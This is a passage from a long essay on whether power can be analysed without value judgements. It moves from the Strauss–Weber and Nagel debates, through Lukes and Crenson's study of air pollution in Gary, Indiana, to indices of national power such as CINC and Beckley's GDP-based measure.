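Voegelin made a similar attack in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). He thought that Plato, Aristotle and the Christian philosophers had offered a science of human order, which modern writers had wrongly dismissed as a set of value judgements. He also accused Weber of treating all values as equal. The political scientist Arnold Brecht replied in 1959 that Weber had said only that nobody can prove ultimate values, not that they are equal. In 1965, in the lecture course that includes *Positivism after Comte*, Strauss answered that this distinction makes no practical difference if science has no test except proof. Strauss may be right about values, but an analyst who cannot prove that tyranny is bad may still be able to establish what power a particular tyrant has, such as whether he can have anyone in the country shot.

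Strauss's examples are more relevant to power than his charge that Weber's view ends in nihilism, because they are meant to show that value-free description fails even as description. In the most famous example, Strauss said that Weber's rule would let a social scientist describe the overt acts committed in concentration camps and analyse the motives behind them, but not use the word "cruelty", since it implies a value judgement. Strauss argued that any reader who was not perfectly stupid would see that the acts were cruel, and that the author would be suppressing something he knew, which Weber himself would have called intellectual dishonesty. Strauss compared this to a children's game in which you lose if you say certain words and your playmates keep tempting you to say them.

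This complaint is effective, but it is partly about candour. If every reader can see the cruelty from the facts, then no facts are missing. A more serious problem is how the author chose those facts. *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005), a blog essay, points out that keeping facts and values apart requires splitting words such as "cruel" and "brave" into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. This may not be possible. Someone who could not see what is bad about cruelty might be unable to recognise new cases of it, and would not know which details of camp life a description must include.

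Brecht saw nothing wrong with using "cruelty", "crime" or "slums" in a scientific work, so long as the author applies them by known standards that nobody is disputing. Strauss replied that for someone who thinks all value judgements lack rational support, the standards are always in dispute, so a consistent relativist would have to put "cruelty" in quotation marks. Strauss's requirement seems too strict. Two people who disagree about whether morality has any rational basis can still agree that torturing prisoners for amusement counts as cruel, just as two people can agree that a chess move is illegal without believing that the rules of chess are true.

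Even if Strauss is right about cruelty, it does not follow that he is right about power. To estimate how much power a camp commandant had, a historian would ask whom he could order killed, who could overrule him, and whether guards or prisoners could refuse. Leaving out the cruelty would give readers a badly false picture of the camp, but would not make the estimate of the commandant's power any less accurate. (Machiavelli called Agathocles cruel and still asked, as a separate question, why he lasted so long.)

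Strauss's argument about statesmen bears more directly on power. In *What is Political Philosophy?*, Strauss (1957) wrote that someone who refuses to distinguish great statesmen from mediocrities and insane impostors may make a good bibliographer but has nothing relevant to say about politics. He also argued there that people rarely disagree about what victory, the general's goal, means, but constantly disagree about the common good, which is the statesman's goal.

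To tell a genuine statesman from an imitation, a historian needs some view of the common good, and Strauss is right that any history of statesmanship will contain moral judgements, whether or not the author admits it. But an impostor can be more powerful than a statesman. If a historian ranked the impostor's power lower because his aims were mad, the ranking would mislead the people who most needed to know how much he could do. Measuring power requires distinguishing a leader who influences events from one who only appears to, like the chameleon among Dahl's senators. This takes evidence about causes, such as what happened when the leader was ill or changed his mind.

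Strauss also offered what he considered the simplest proof that a value-free political science is impossible. He argued that political scientists must define the state or civil society to say which things are political, and that nobody can define a society without mentioning its purpose, which then serves as a standard for judging it. In 1919 Weber had defined the state by its means instead, because some state or other had taken on almost every task. He called it the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of force in a territory, where "legitimate" meant that people accept it as legitimate. Strauss objected that such a definition fits only the modern state.

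That objection may be historically sound, since many medieval kings had no such monopoly. But a standard taken from a purpose need not be a moral one. Augustine's robbers have a purpose too, and an observer can judge how well their band is organised for getting loot without approving of robbery. Strauss compared social science with medicine, which has to assume that health is good. But a toxicologist can measure how much arsenic kills a man, and the result is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. If Strauss's proof works, it shows that goals enter the definition of political things, but not that the analyst must share or approve of those goals.

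### Nagel's two kinds of value judgement

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel published a careful reply to Strauss in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In a section of chapter 13 called *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Nagel asks whether social scientists' differing values prevent them from reaching the kind of agreement that natural scientists reach. According to Schliesser's *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss*, Nagel conceded that many apparently factual descriptions of social life contain a type of value judgement, that the factual and evaluative parts of a word are often hard to separate, and that people attach value to means as well as ends.

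But Nagel thought that Strauss had confused two senses of "value judgement". An *appraising* judgement expresses approval or disapproval of an ideal, or of an action or institution because of such an ideal. A *characterising* judgement estimates how far a particular case fits a recognised type. In Nagel's example, a physiologist who examines an animal's blood makes a characterising judgement when she decides whether the shortage of red cells is severe enough to count as anaemia, a word with no precise boundary. If she also says that anaemia is undesirable, she makes a separate, appraising judgement, which the first does not require.

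In his 1965 lectures, Strauss asked whether Nagel was not admitting that anaemia is a defect. He added that a crook may be useful to the police as an informer but is still despicable, and that a family may prefer a broken chair to a sound one because the broken one is an heirloom, though it is still defective.

The example of the chair supports Nagel more than Strauss. A chair is for sitting on, so the word "chair" implies a standard, but one can apply that standard without wanting anyone to sit down. Similarly, a saboteur has to know which of the enemy's bridges are sound, even though he wants to destroy them. The crook is a better example for Strauss, because "despicable" does express disapproval, and many people who call someone a crook mean to express it too. The same word can therefore be used to judge whether something meets a standard or to express approval or disapproval. Nagel never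 denied this, and claimed only that the two kinds of judgement can be separated.

Strauss had come close to drawing the same distinction. Weber had argued that Calvinist theology was a major cause of the capitalist spirit, through the way Calvin's followers interpreted predestination. In 1949 Strauss objected that this interpretation corrupted Calvin's teaching, and that Weber had got the history wrong because he refused to say so. But Strauss granted that calling it a corruption does not settle whether it was bad, since people who dislike Calvinism might be glad of it. In Nagel's terms, saying that the followers departed from Calvin is a characterising judgement, and regretting that they did is an appraising one.

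Nagel's distinction does not depend on any particular theory of ethics. Franco, in *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, connects Nagel's defence of value neutrality with emotivism, the theory that moral statements express attitudes, and considers whether the two can be separated. They can be in the case of power, because a person who believes that moral statements are objectively true can still distinguish the claim that a tyrant controls the army from the claim that he ought not to.

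The political theorist Felix Oppenheim applied the distinction to political concepts. He wanted to define them without evaluative terms, so that people with different moral views could communicate and social scientists could do empirical work. According to Schliesser, Oppenheim cited Nagel when he argued in 1970 that claims that one person has greater ability than another can be tested empirically and are characterising judgements. If power is a kind of ability, claims about who has more power should be characterising judgements too.

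This is convincing when two people's abilities lie on one scale. If one minister can get 100 officials to work on a Sunday and another can get only 50 of the same officials to do so, the first has more power over them in that matter. It is less convincing when the scopes differ, as with two offices that can each build things the other cannot. Nagel assumes a recognised type already exists and asks how far the case fits it, but to measure power in general, somebody first has to decide what to count.

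The philosopher Anna Alexandrova raised a similar difficulty for Nagel in a 2018 article on whether the science of well-being can be objective, and Schliesser endorses her criticism. She calls some scientific hypotheses mixed claims because the definition of one of their variables presupposes a value judgement. For example, before researchers can report that long commutes reduce well-being, they must decide what well-being consists of, which is partly a decision about what is good for people. Nagel's distinction does not remove this judgement, because researchers must make it before they have a type to compare cases with.

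Steven Lukes claims that power is an evaluative concept, which would make statements about power mixed claims too. The arguments of Socrates, Augustine and Strauss don't show that he is right. A measure of well-being arguably needs a theory of what is good, but the weights in a measure of power can come from what people actually want or, as Dahl advised, from the purpose of the research. Weber could have accepted Dahl's advice, because Weber let values guide the choice of what to study.

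### MacIntyre on managerial effectiveness

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) attacks a different part of Weber's account. Weber described bureaucracies in which officials match means to ends efficiently and leave the choice of ends to others. MacIntyre sees the manager as the typical figure in such a world. A manager treats the organisation's goals as given and claims only to be effective at achieving them, which sounds like a technical claim that anyone could accept whatever their values.

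MacIntyre denies that effectiveness is morally neutral. In his view, the idea of effectiveness belongs to a way of life in which people constantly manipulate others into compliance, and managers appeal to their effectiveness at this to justify their authority. He also thinks much of the effectiveness they claim is fictional. To be as effective as they claim, managers would need law-like generalisations about how people behave, like those engineers have about steel, and he argues that social scientists have not produced any.

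The first of these arguments is strong against using effectiveness as a justification. A manager who says "obey me, because I get results" assumes that the results are worth having and that his methods are acceptable. The argument also gives reason to distrust descriptions, since someone who praises a manager for "handling" his staff may leave out that he frightened them. But we can still measure what the manager can do. Suppose that two in ten workers would do unpaid overtime if he said nothing, and nine in ten would do it if he threatened to dismiss them. By Dahl's formula, his power over a typical worker in this matter, using that threat, is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A union organiser who thinks the threat outrageous and a shareholder who approves of it would calculate the same figure.

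MacIntyre's other argument poses a bigger problem for measurement, although it contains no moral premise. The figure of 0.7 is a prediction about how workers would respond, and if human behaviour is deeply unpredictable, nobody can justify such figures. MacIntyre gives several reasons to think it is. Nobody can predict a radically new idea, because anyone who predicted the wheel in detail would already have invented it. People cannot reliably predict their own decisions before making them, and each side in a conflict tries to be hard to predict. Accidents also make behaviour harder to predict.

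He accepted that timetables, habits and statistical regularities make much of social life predictable. A manager who has made the same threat every month for ten years can probably rely on the estimate. It is least reliable in a new situation, such as the first morning all the workers refuse together.

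## Steven Lukes and air pollution in Gary, Indiana

When a manager threatens to dismiss people, an observer can see whether they give in. But a company that dominates a town may never need to threaten anyone. If councillors don't regulate its smoke because they can guess how it would react, an observer has no order, refusal or vote to record. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) reprinted his 1974 argument that nobody can identify this kind of power without taking a view of other people's interests. His best evidence came from two steel cities in Indiana, but the dispute began in New Haven, Connecticut.

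### Counting victories in New Haven

In the 1950s the sociologists Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills described American society as run by small elites. Dahl replied in 1958 that neither had tested this claim. He wrote that a strict test requires a well-defined group, a fair sample of key decisions on which that group disagrees with others, and evidence that the group regularly gets its way.

For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he recorded who had proposed the winning alternative, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals had failed. He counted these as personal successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, so Dahl concluded that the city had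 no single ruling elite. He also thought that voters had indirect influence, because politicians worried about the next election.

Unlike Dahl's formula for power, this count refers to what people want, because a researcher cannot record a defeat without knowing what the loser wanted. But it does not require a moral judgement, since a researcher who thought the redevelopment of New Haven was a disaster would list the same winners as one who approved of it.

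### Issues that never come up

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that power has a second face, often called agenda power. People also exercise power when they create or reinforce barriers that keep inconvenient issues out of public debate, which leaves researchers no decision to count. Bachrach and Baratz used the term *nondecision* for a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, ideally before anyone has voiced it. They found that Baltimore's mayor and business leaders had deflected black residents' demands by making certain appointments and setting up task forces on poverty.

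Dahl wrote that almost any dissatisfied group in New Haven would find a spokesman among the politically active. But as Lukes points out, Dahl studied groups that got a hearing and never looked at attempts that failed.

Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, replied that for every event there are infinitely many others that did not happen, and asked which of these a researcher should treat as important. He was willing to include outcomes that many residents had wanted and not got, but not outcomes that an outsider had picked without reference to what residents wanted. Bachrach and Baratz largely accepted this in their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*. They said that a researcher who finds no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are.

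### East Chicago and Gary

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had taken so long to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbours, East Chicago and Gary, which had similar populations and equally dirty air. According to Lukes, East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

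East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary was dominated by one, U.S. Steel, which had built the city from 1906 onwards. Crenson inferred that for a long time the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to stop anyone raising the issue. When people did raise it, the company frustrated them for several more years by refusing to take a position. One campaigner remembered that executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", but never did anything either way. He thought that something might have been achieved if there had been a fight. The issue finally emerged largely because the federal or state government threatened to act, and Crenson argued that U.S. Steel then influenced the content of the ordinance without acting.

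A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, especially since Gary had a strong party organisation and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties also tended to keep it from becoming one, because clean air provides few of the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue. If this was true in Gary, the party organisation would have helped the campaigners, which makes the company a likelier cause of the delay.

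The interviews leave open one explanation other than fear of the company. People in a city that depends on a single employer may keep quiet because they want growth more than clean air. Crenson also found that cities tended to ignore dirty air where business development was a local concern.

### Lukes's third dimension

Lukes called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional. He objected that both looked for power only where people's conscious wants conflict. He added a third dimension, in which the powerful prevent others from having grievances by shaping what they notice, believe and want. Where this works, researchers have no hidden complaint to uncover.

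In 1974 Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone in a way that is contrary to their interests. He took people's real interests to be what they would want if they could choose with relative autonomy, and in particular independently of whoever has power over them. Someone in Gary who had never thought about the smoke could therefore still have a real interest in clean air. Hobbes and Russell had included the powerful person's goals in their definitions, but Lukes included the interests of the person affected, who may not know what those interests are.

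To show that someone has exercised power in this way, a researcher has to justify a claim about what people would otherwise have thought or done, and identify the mechanism that prevented it. Lukes thought Crenson had done both. Other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, and East Chicago shows what similar people did where no single company dominated.

Lukes admitted that Gary was an easy case, because hardly anyone disputes the value of not being poisoned. In harder cases he recommended watching what people do when power over them weakens or a way out appears. For example, outsiders have often thought the Indian caste system rested on genuine consensus, but at various times large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which taught equality and offered an escape from caste.

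Ted Benton objected in 1981 that the observer still has to choose which imagined circumstances would reveal someone's real interests, and decide when enough of the power has been removed. This is a problem even in Gary, because nearly everyone would want clean air if no jobs would be lost, but many steelworkers would not if the mill would close. Lukes explicitly assumed that pollution control need not mean unemployment, but a steelworker in 1955 could not be sure of that.

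### Why Lukes thought power was essentially contested

Lukes held that "interests" is an evaluative word, since saying that a policy is in someone's interest gives at least some reason for it. He therefore called his view of power "ineradicably evaluative", and said the same of its rivals. In his account, Dahl's view uses a liberal conception of interests, which equates them with the preferences people show when they take part in politics. Bachrach and Baratz's reformist conception also includes wants that the political system ignores, and Lukes's own radical conception includes wants that people would have if they could choose more freely.

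He also called power an *essentially contested concept*, a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. Gallie meant a concept whose users will always disagree about its proper use, although each can give respectable arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is in oils can examine the paint, but examining the picture may not help them agree on whether it is a work of art, because they weigh the features that make something art differently. Gallie thought such disputes are still about a single concept because everyone involved starts from the same exemplary cases. Lukes thought that people with different moral and political views may similarly agree about all the facts and still disagree about where power lies.

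People generally consider Gallie's examples, such as art and democracy, to be achievements, so a dispute about whether something counts as one of them is partly about its merit. Power is not obviously like this. A resident who admired U.S. Steel and a resident who hated it would both want to know how much it could get away with. Haugaard (2010), in an article also called *Power*, explains the endless disagreement differently, arguing that power is a family-resemblance concept, meaning that the word covers several related things, including power to, power over and domination. If so, Dahl may have been studying who wins open contests, while Lukes was studying something different, who benefits when no contest takes place.

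### What Lukes withdrew

In the second edition, Lukes called his 1974 definition a mistake. It covered only the exercise of power, not the capacity for it, and left out people who are powerful by advancing the interests of others, as good teachers are. He had defined domination, which is only one kind of power. He also regretted discussing only pairs of actors and treating each actor's interests as unitary. A Gary steelworker, for instance, has separate interests in his health and his wages. Lukes now preferred to define power as the ability to bring about significant effects by furthering one's own interests or by affecting those of others, for better or worse.

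Lukes kept his claim about values but put more weight on a different argument for it. To compare two people's power overall, he wrote, one has to judge which outcomes matter more. A judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one who cannot, even if the second can choose from a wider range of lesser sentences. Lukes is right that the comparison requires such a judgement, but it need not be the analyst's own. An analyst with no opinion about capital punishment can still find out that most defendants would accept almost any other sentence to avoid execution.

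Lukes also no longer thought that there was a canonical set of real interests. He wrote that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, which the researcher must justify. This is close to Dahl's advice to decide what is comparable according to the purpose of the research. But if the researcher's purpose can determine what counts as an interest, it is hard to see why every use of the concept must involve a moral judgement.

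### Morriss on power as an ability

The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, treats power as an ability and asks what people want the concept for. According to Lukes, Morriss distinguishes three contexts. In practical contexts, people need to know what others can do for them or to them, as a spy does when choosing whom to bribe. In moral contexts, people use facts about power to assign responsibility, since someone who could not have prevented a disaster is not to blame for it. In evaluative contexts, people judge a society by how far its citizens can meet their own needs or are free from the power of others. Evaluation is therefore one use of the concept rather than part of its meaning.

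For Gary, this means asking what U.S. Steel was able to do. Suppose the council would have passed an ordinance within a year if the company had announced in 1950 that it would accept smoke controls, and would have passed nothing if it had announced its opposition. The company could then have decided the matter either way. This would be true even if clean air were bad for people.

Morriss also thought a society can be criticised if its arrangements leave people powerless, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw the harm. Lukes replied that powerlessness and domination are harder to separate than this suggests, because the powerful include those who could remedy other people's powerlessness but fail to. In his view, calling someone powerful means holding them at least partly responsible for what happens.

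This reply is strongest when the alleged exercise of power consists of doing nothing. Many organisations in Gary presumably said nothing about the smoke. Lukes recognises that a researcher who singles out U.S. Steel's silence needs some baseline for what the company might have been expected to do. Such expectations are often moral, but the researcher can also compare the effects of each silence. If a statement from U.S. Steel would have changed the council's vote and one from the local florists would not, the company's silence mattered more, regardless of who had a duty to speak.

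### Was U.S. Steel powerful or lucky?

The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from getting what one wants. As Lukes and Haglund report his definitions, an actor's *luck* is the probability that it gets what it wants without trying, and its *decisiveness* is how much trying raises that probability. An actor has more power if it is decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people.

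Suppose a town council whose members care mainly about growth would leave a company's smoke unregulated with a probability of 0.9 if the company did nothing, and 0.95 if it lobbied. The company's luck is 0.9 and its decisiveness, the difference its lobbying makes, is 0.05. In a second town, where the councillors want clean air, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so its luck is 0.2 and its decisiveness is 0.6. The company is more likely to get its way in the first town, but its record in the second is better evidence of power, because there it overcomes opposition.

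Keith Dowding, a political scientist who applies rational choice theory to power, developed this into the idea of *systematic luck*, in which some social positions regularly bring people what they want without their having to act. He warned against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. In his reading, Gary's residents faced a collective action problem. They may well have felt that clean-air policies would reduce their chances of employment, since a town that regulates alone puts its mills at a disadvantage. The solution would be pollution controls across the United States, or worldwide if foreign competition then hurt American steel.

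This plausibly explains why a steelworker might have kept quiet, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because East Chicago faced the same competition and acted in 1949. East Chicago may have been bolder because it had several employers and so had less to fear from any one of them. If so, the explanation again involves how much damage U.S. Steel could do to Gary.

Barry's definitions also give an odd result here if applied mechanically. If councillors do nothing because they expect the company to retaliate, the company gets what it wants without trying, which counts as luck. A better test is to imagine that the councillors knew U.S. Steel could no longer retaliate. If they would then have passed an ordinance, the company's power explains the delay. If they would still not have acted because they wanted growth, the company was lucky. Crenson's findings about reputation support the first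 answer but don't prove it. Neither answer depends on what was good for the residents.

Lukes and Haglund reply that luck explains nothing, because calling a regular advantage luck leaves out how it arose and what keeps it going. People develop reputations for power partly by demonstrating power. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of miners in the Appalachians, where the mine owners first won open struggles, then controlled the agenda, until eventually the miners acquiesced. A researcher who looked only at the last stage would see no conflict and might conclude that the owners were lucky to have such compliant workers. U.S. Steel's reputation was no accident either, since the company had built Gary and provided the city's prosperity.

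This is a good objection to the word "luck", but it is a historical argument that someone who thought the mine owners were in the right could accept. Lukes and Haglund go further and claim that every conception of power is normatively loaded. Dowding's conception, they say, takes inequality out of politics by presenting it as fortune. Hearing capitalists called lucky may make readers less inclined to object to them, but that would be an effect of using the definition. Anyone applying it would still classify cases by what the company could do and what would have happened otherwise.

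### Definitions without norms

Dowding later argued that political scientists should make their definitions as non-normative as possible, because this brings moral disagreements into the open. If two people first agree about what U.S. Steel could have done, they can argue about whether it should have done so without also arguing about the word "power". He acknowledged that neutral terms do not always stay neutral. Psychologists once used "imbecile" for anyone with an IQ between 26 and 50, and the public turned the word into an insult.

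The political theorist Pamela Pansardi has proposed a non-normative theory of domination as well as power. Domination is harder to define this way than power, because most people use the word as a reproach. Under such a definition, a historian might establish that U.S. Steel dominated Gary from facts such as how many residents depended on the company and how little they could do to it in return. The company's admirers could accept this finding and still believe that the domination was good for Gary.

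A historian still needs a reason to investigate clean air rather than one of the countless other things that did not happen in Gary. Crenson's reason, as Lukes quotes it, was "the opinion of the observer concerning the value of human life". This opinion determined what he studied but did not affect what he found out about U.S. Steel.

The most difficult case for a non-normative theory is a resident who truly did not mind the smoke. A researcher could still ask whether he would have minded if he had grown up in East Chicago, and whether the company caused the difference. If it did, the company had power over what he wanted. The researcher can say this without deciding which attitude was in the resident's real interest, and has to decide that only to claim that the company also harmed him by making him content.

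## Measuring the power of states

To measure U.S. Steel's power over Gary, a researcher has to work out what the councillors would have done if the company had been weaker. Most researchers who compare the power of states avoid such questions by counting each state's resources, such as soldiers, factories and money. If these make a state powerful, anyone with good statistics can compare two states without knowing what either wants. Dahl, who regarded resources as inert, distrusted this method. But *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that most scholars of conflict now measure power in a way closer to that of Hans Morgenthau, who listed the elements of national power, than to Dahl's.

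### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced in 1972. It belongs to the Correlates of War Project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars and their causes. The current release, described in the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers every year from 1816 to 2022. The index combines six quantities: military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. Researchers calculate it in three steps:

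1. For each quantity, add up the figures for all states in a given year.
2. Divide each state's figure by that total, which gives the state's share of the world's soldiers, steel and so on.
3. Average the state's six shares.

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) illustrates this with invented numbers. A state with 300,000 of the world's 20 million soldiers has a share of 0.015. If a state's six shares are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, its score is their average, 0.031, or about 3 per cent of the world's capabilities. When a figure is missing, the project averages the others. It has all six figures for about 83 per cent of its entries.

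This formula does not include goals. The project defined power as "the ability of a nation to exercise and resist influence" and did not claim that the formula measures it. It said that power and material capabilities are not identical, and that it had not set out to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy or war. Anyone who treats a CINC score as an amount of power therefore claims more than the project did.

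But a purpose guided the choice of what to count. The project set out to measure resources that a nation could use in militarised disputes, so it counts soldiers only if their government intends them for use against foreign adversaries and keeps them ready for combat. It leaves out reserves, and usually frontier guards and gendarmes, even in countries such as Switzerland and Costa Rica that had no other forces. A measure of how well governments could put down rebellions would include the gendarmes, and a measure of how well they could resist invasion would include the Swiss militia. The project recognised that islands are easier to defend, but it left out geography because the effect of location depends on which two states one is comparing.

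The equal weights also affect the scores. Version 3.0 of the data contained a typing error that gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Soldiers count for a sixth of the score, so Russia's share of the world's soldiers fell by about 6 × 0.06 = 0.36. The error had therefore added more than a third of the world's soldiers to Russia's army but only about doubled its score. Steel has the same weight, so producing an extra 36 per cent of the world's steel would have raised Russia's score by the same amount.

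A comparison of China and the United States shows why this is a problem. In version 5.0 of the data, China scored about 0.22 in 2012 and the United States about 0.14. China then made nearly half of the world's steel, and the United States about 6 per cent. That difference of roughly 40 percentage points, divided by six, contributes about 0.067 to China's total lead of 0.08. China also had more people, city dwellers and soldiers, and used more energy. The United States led only in military spending, by a wide margin. China commissioned its first aircraft carrier that year, when the United States had at least ten.

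The political scientist Phil Arena objected to this ranking. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, he argued that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and does not adjust for the quality of armed forces, and that few observers would put China first. Duck of Minerva adds that the ranking might be true in one sense, since the United States might be unable to conquer China in a total war. A huge population and a large steel industry make a country hard to conquer, but they are much less useful for sending a fleet to another continent.

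### Beckley's alternative

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks it is a mistake to measure power by gross resources. In his 2018 article *The Power of Nations*, he argued that a state has to spend much of what it produces on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, and can use only the remainder to influence other states. Measures that ignore these costs exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. In his book *Unrivaled*, he proposed drawing up a balance sheet for each country and subtracting liabilities from assets, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*.

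Few countries have good enough records for such a balance sheet, especially in the nineteenth century, so Beckley used a simple substitute:

power = GDP × GDP per capita

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP per capita is GDP divided by population. The formula multiplies the two, which is the same as GDP² ÷ population. If two countries have the same GDP and one has twice as many people, the more populous country gets half the score. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) would rank that country higher if the two were otherwise alike, because it counts additional people as an asset.

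The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China's GDP was about 190 billion dollars, at 1990 prices, and Britain's about 100 billion. But GDP per capita was about 530 dollars in China and 3,190 in Britain. Multiplying each country's GDP by its GDP per capita puts Britain ahead by about three to one. The product fits the history better than GDP alone does, since Britain had twice defeated China in the Opium Wars and China was unable to attack Britain.

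*The Power of Nations Code* (2021), a blog post by thirdwave that reruns part of Beckley's analysis, explains how he tested his measure on many conflicts. For each comparison, he divided one side's score by the sum of both sides' scores. On Maddison's figures, Britain's fraction in 1870 is 0.35 by GDP and 0.76 by Beckley's measure. A regression then estimates how well the fractions predict whether the side that started a conflict won it. The blogger recalculated Beckley's measure from the GDP and population figures in his published data and got the same values.

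Beckley reported that his measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross measures did. He also examined four long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other had more net resources: Britain and China (1839–1911), Japan and China (1874–1945), Germany and Russia (1891–1917), and the United States and the Soviet Union (1946–1991). In his account, the side with more net resources prevailed each time. CINC ranked the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the two decades before the Soviet collapse. When Beckley reran recent studies from leading journals with his measure in place of the original one, the statistical model fitted the data better in most of them.

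These tests are sensible, especially the four rivalries, because cases where two measures disagree are the most informative. But four cases are few, and the one between Japan and China is less clear than it looks. Japan won its war with China in 1895, and in the 1930s it seized Manchuria and many of China's largest cities. Yet it never forced China to surrender, partly because China had so much land to retreat into and so many people to recruit. Beckley's measure counts those people only as a burden. That may be nearly right for measuring a state's power to invade a neighbour, but it is wrong for measuring its power to survive an invasion.

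Beckley's argument implies subtraction, but his formula multiplies, which gives strange results outside the great powers. At market exchange rates in 2015, India's GDP was about three times Switzerland's, but Switzerland's GDP per capita was about fifty times India's. The formula therefore makes Switzerland more than fifteen times as powerful as India, although adjusting for India's lower prices brings the two much closer. In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed a measure closer to Beckley's reasoning, called surplus domestic product, which subtracts from each country's GDP an estimate of what its people need to subsist. This gives a large, poor country little credit for production that its people have to consume, without giving a small, rich one an enormous bonus.

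To show that his measure was better than CINC, Beckley had to choose something for both to predict, and he chose which side wins a conflict. His reason for preferring his formula therefore depends on a goal, although the formula itself does not include one. A researcher who wanted to predict which states get their way in trade negotiations might find another formula better. Neither choice involves a moral judgement, since the side that wins a war may have been wrong to fight it.

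Other indices define power in terms of goals but leave goals out of the calculation. A codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School presents several that define power as a state's potential to realise its desired outcomes, which is close to Russell's definition. But these indices measure material capabilities, so two states with the same resources would get the same score even if one wanted to keep its borders and the other wanted an empire.

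### Baldwin and the paradox of unrealised power

The Vietnam War is a difficult case for all these indices. In the mid-1960s, the United States had about a fifth of the world's capabilities by CINC, and North Vietnam had well under 1 per cent. Beckley's measure makes the gap wider, because Americans were much richer. The United States nevertheless withdrew its troops in 1973 without securing South Vietnam, which North Vietnam conquered two years later.

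Political scientists have called such results the paradox of unrealised power. The usual explanation is that the stronger state had the power but lacked the skill or the will to use it. David Baldwin replied in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that the stronger state may not have had the relevant power at all. He compared the usual explanation to saying that someone who lost at cards had a good hand but played it badly. That may be true, but nobody can tell whether the hand was good without knowing the game.

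In Baldwin's view, a resource is an asset only relative to a scope and domain, that is, to what one wants done and whom one wants to do it. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may deter an attack on the United States, but they were little use in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. The same resource can even be a liability, as when a state builds up its army to deter one neighbour and frightens another into joining the enemy.

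This makes the American defeat less paradoxical. The United States had the power to destroy Hanoi, but it wanted a South Vietnamese government that could survive without American troops, and bombing could not produce the loyalty and competence such a government needed. The explanation that the United States lacked the will is partly right, since it could have fought for longer. But that explanation also involves goals, because North Vietnam's leaders cared more about winning and would accept much heavier losses for it.

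Baldwin advises analysts to specify the purpose for which a state is using its power before they see the result, which makes their claims easier to refute than a CINC score. An analyst who says that American bombing will make North Vietnam stop supplying its forces in the South can turn out to be wrong, while one who says only that the United States is more powerful than North Vietnam has made no definite prediction about the war. A defender of indices could object that if a state with a large army loses, someone can always say afterwards that the army was the wrong resource for that purpose. This objection would be fair if analysts specified the purpose only after seeing the result.

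### Is military force fungible?

Baldwin's objection would matter less if states' main resources were as fungible as money, but he thought they were much less fungible. Money also provides a common measure of value, since we can use prices to compare the worth of different goods, but there are no such prices for exchanging votes at the United Nations for submarines.

Robert Art argued in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996) that military force, though less fungible than money, helps states in many non-military matters. One way is through spillover. During the Cold War, the security that American forces gave Western Europe and Japan made it easier for those countries to open their economies to one another and to the United States. Another way is through linkage, in which a state that protects others asks for something unrelated in return. In the 1960s, while American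 politicians were threatening to bring the troops home, West Germany helped to support the dollar by buying American weapons and agreeing not to exchange its dollars for gold.

Baldwin replied in *Force, Fungibility, and Influence* (1999) that nearly every resource is fungible to some degree, so showing that force has some effect on economic matters settles little. The question is how useful force is compared with other means, such as trade or aid, and at what cost. For example, an army may be a very expensive way to win a small trade concession.

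The disagreement is mostly about degree, and Art seems right to reject the view that armies are useful only for fighting. But his kind of evidence also supports Baldwin's main point. American troops gave the United States influence over West German monetary policy because West Germany feared the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons. France, which had them, exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold in the same decade, and in 1966 told the American forces on its territory to leave. The same army was therefore a strong economic resource in dealing with West Germany and a weak one in dealing with France, a difference that counting American soldiers could not have shown.

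### What an index can predict

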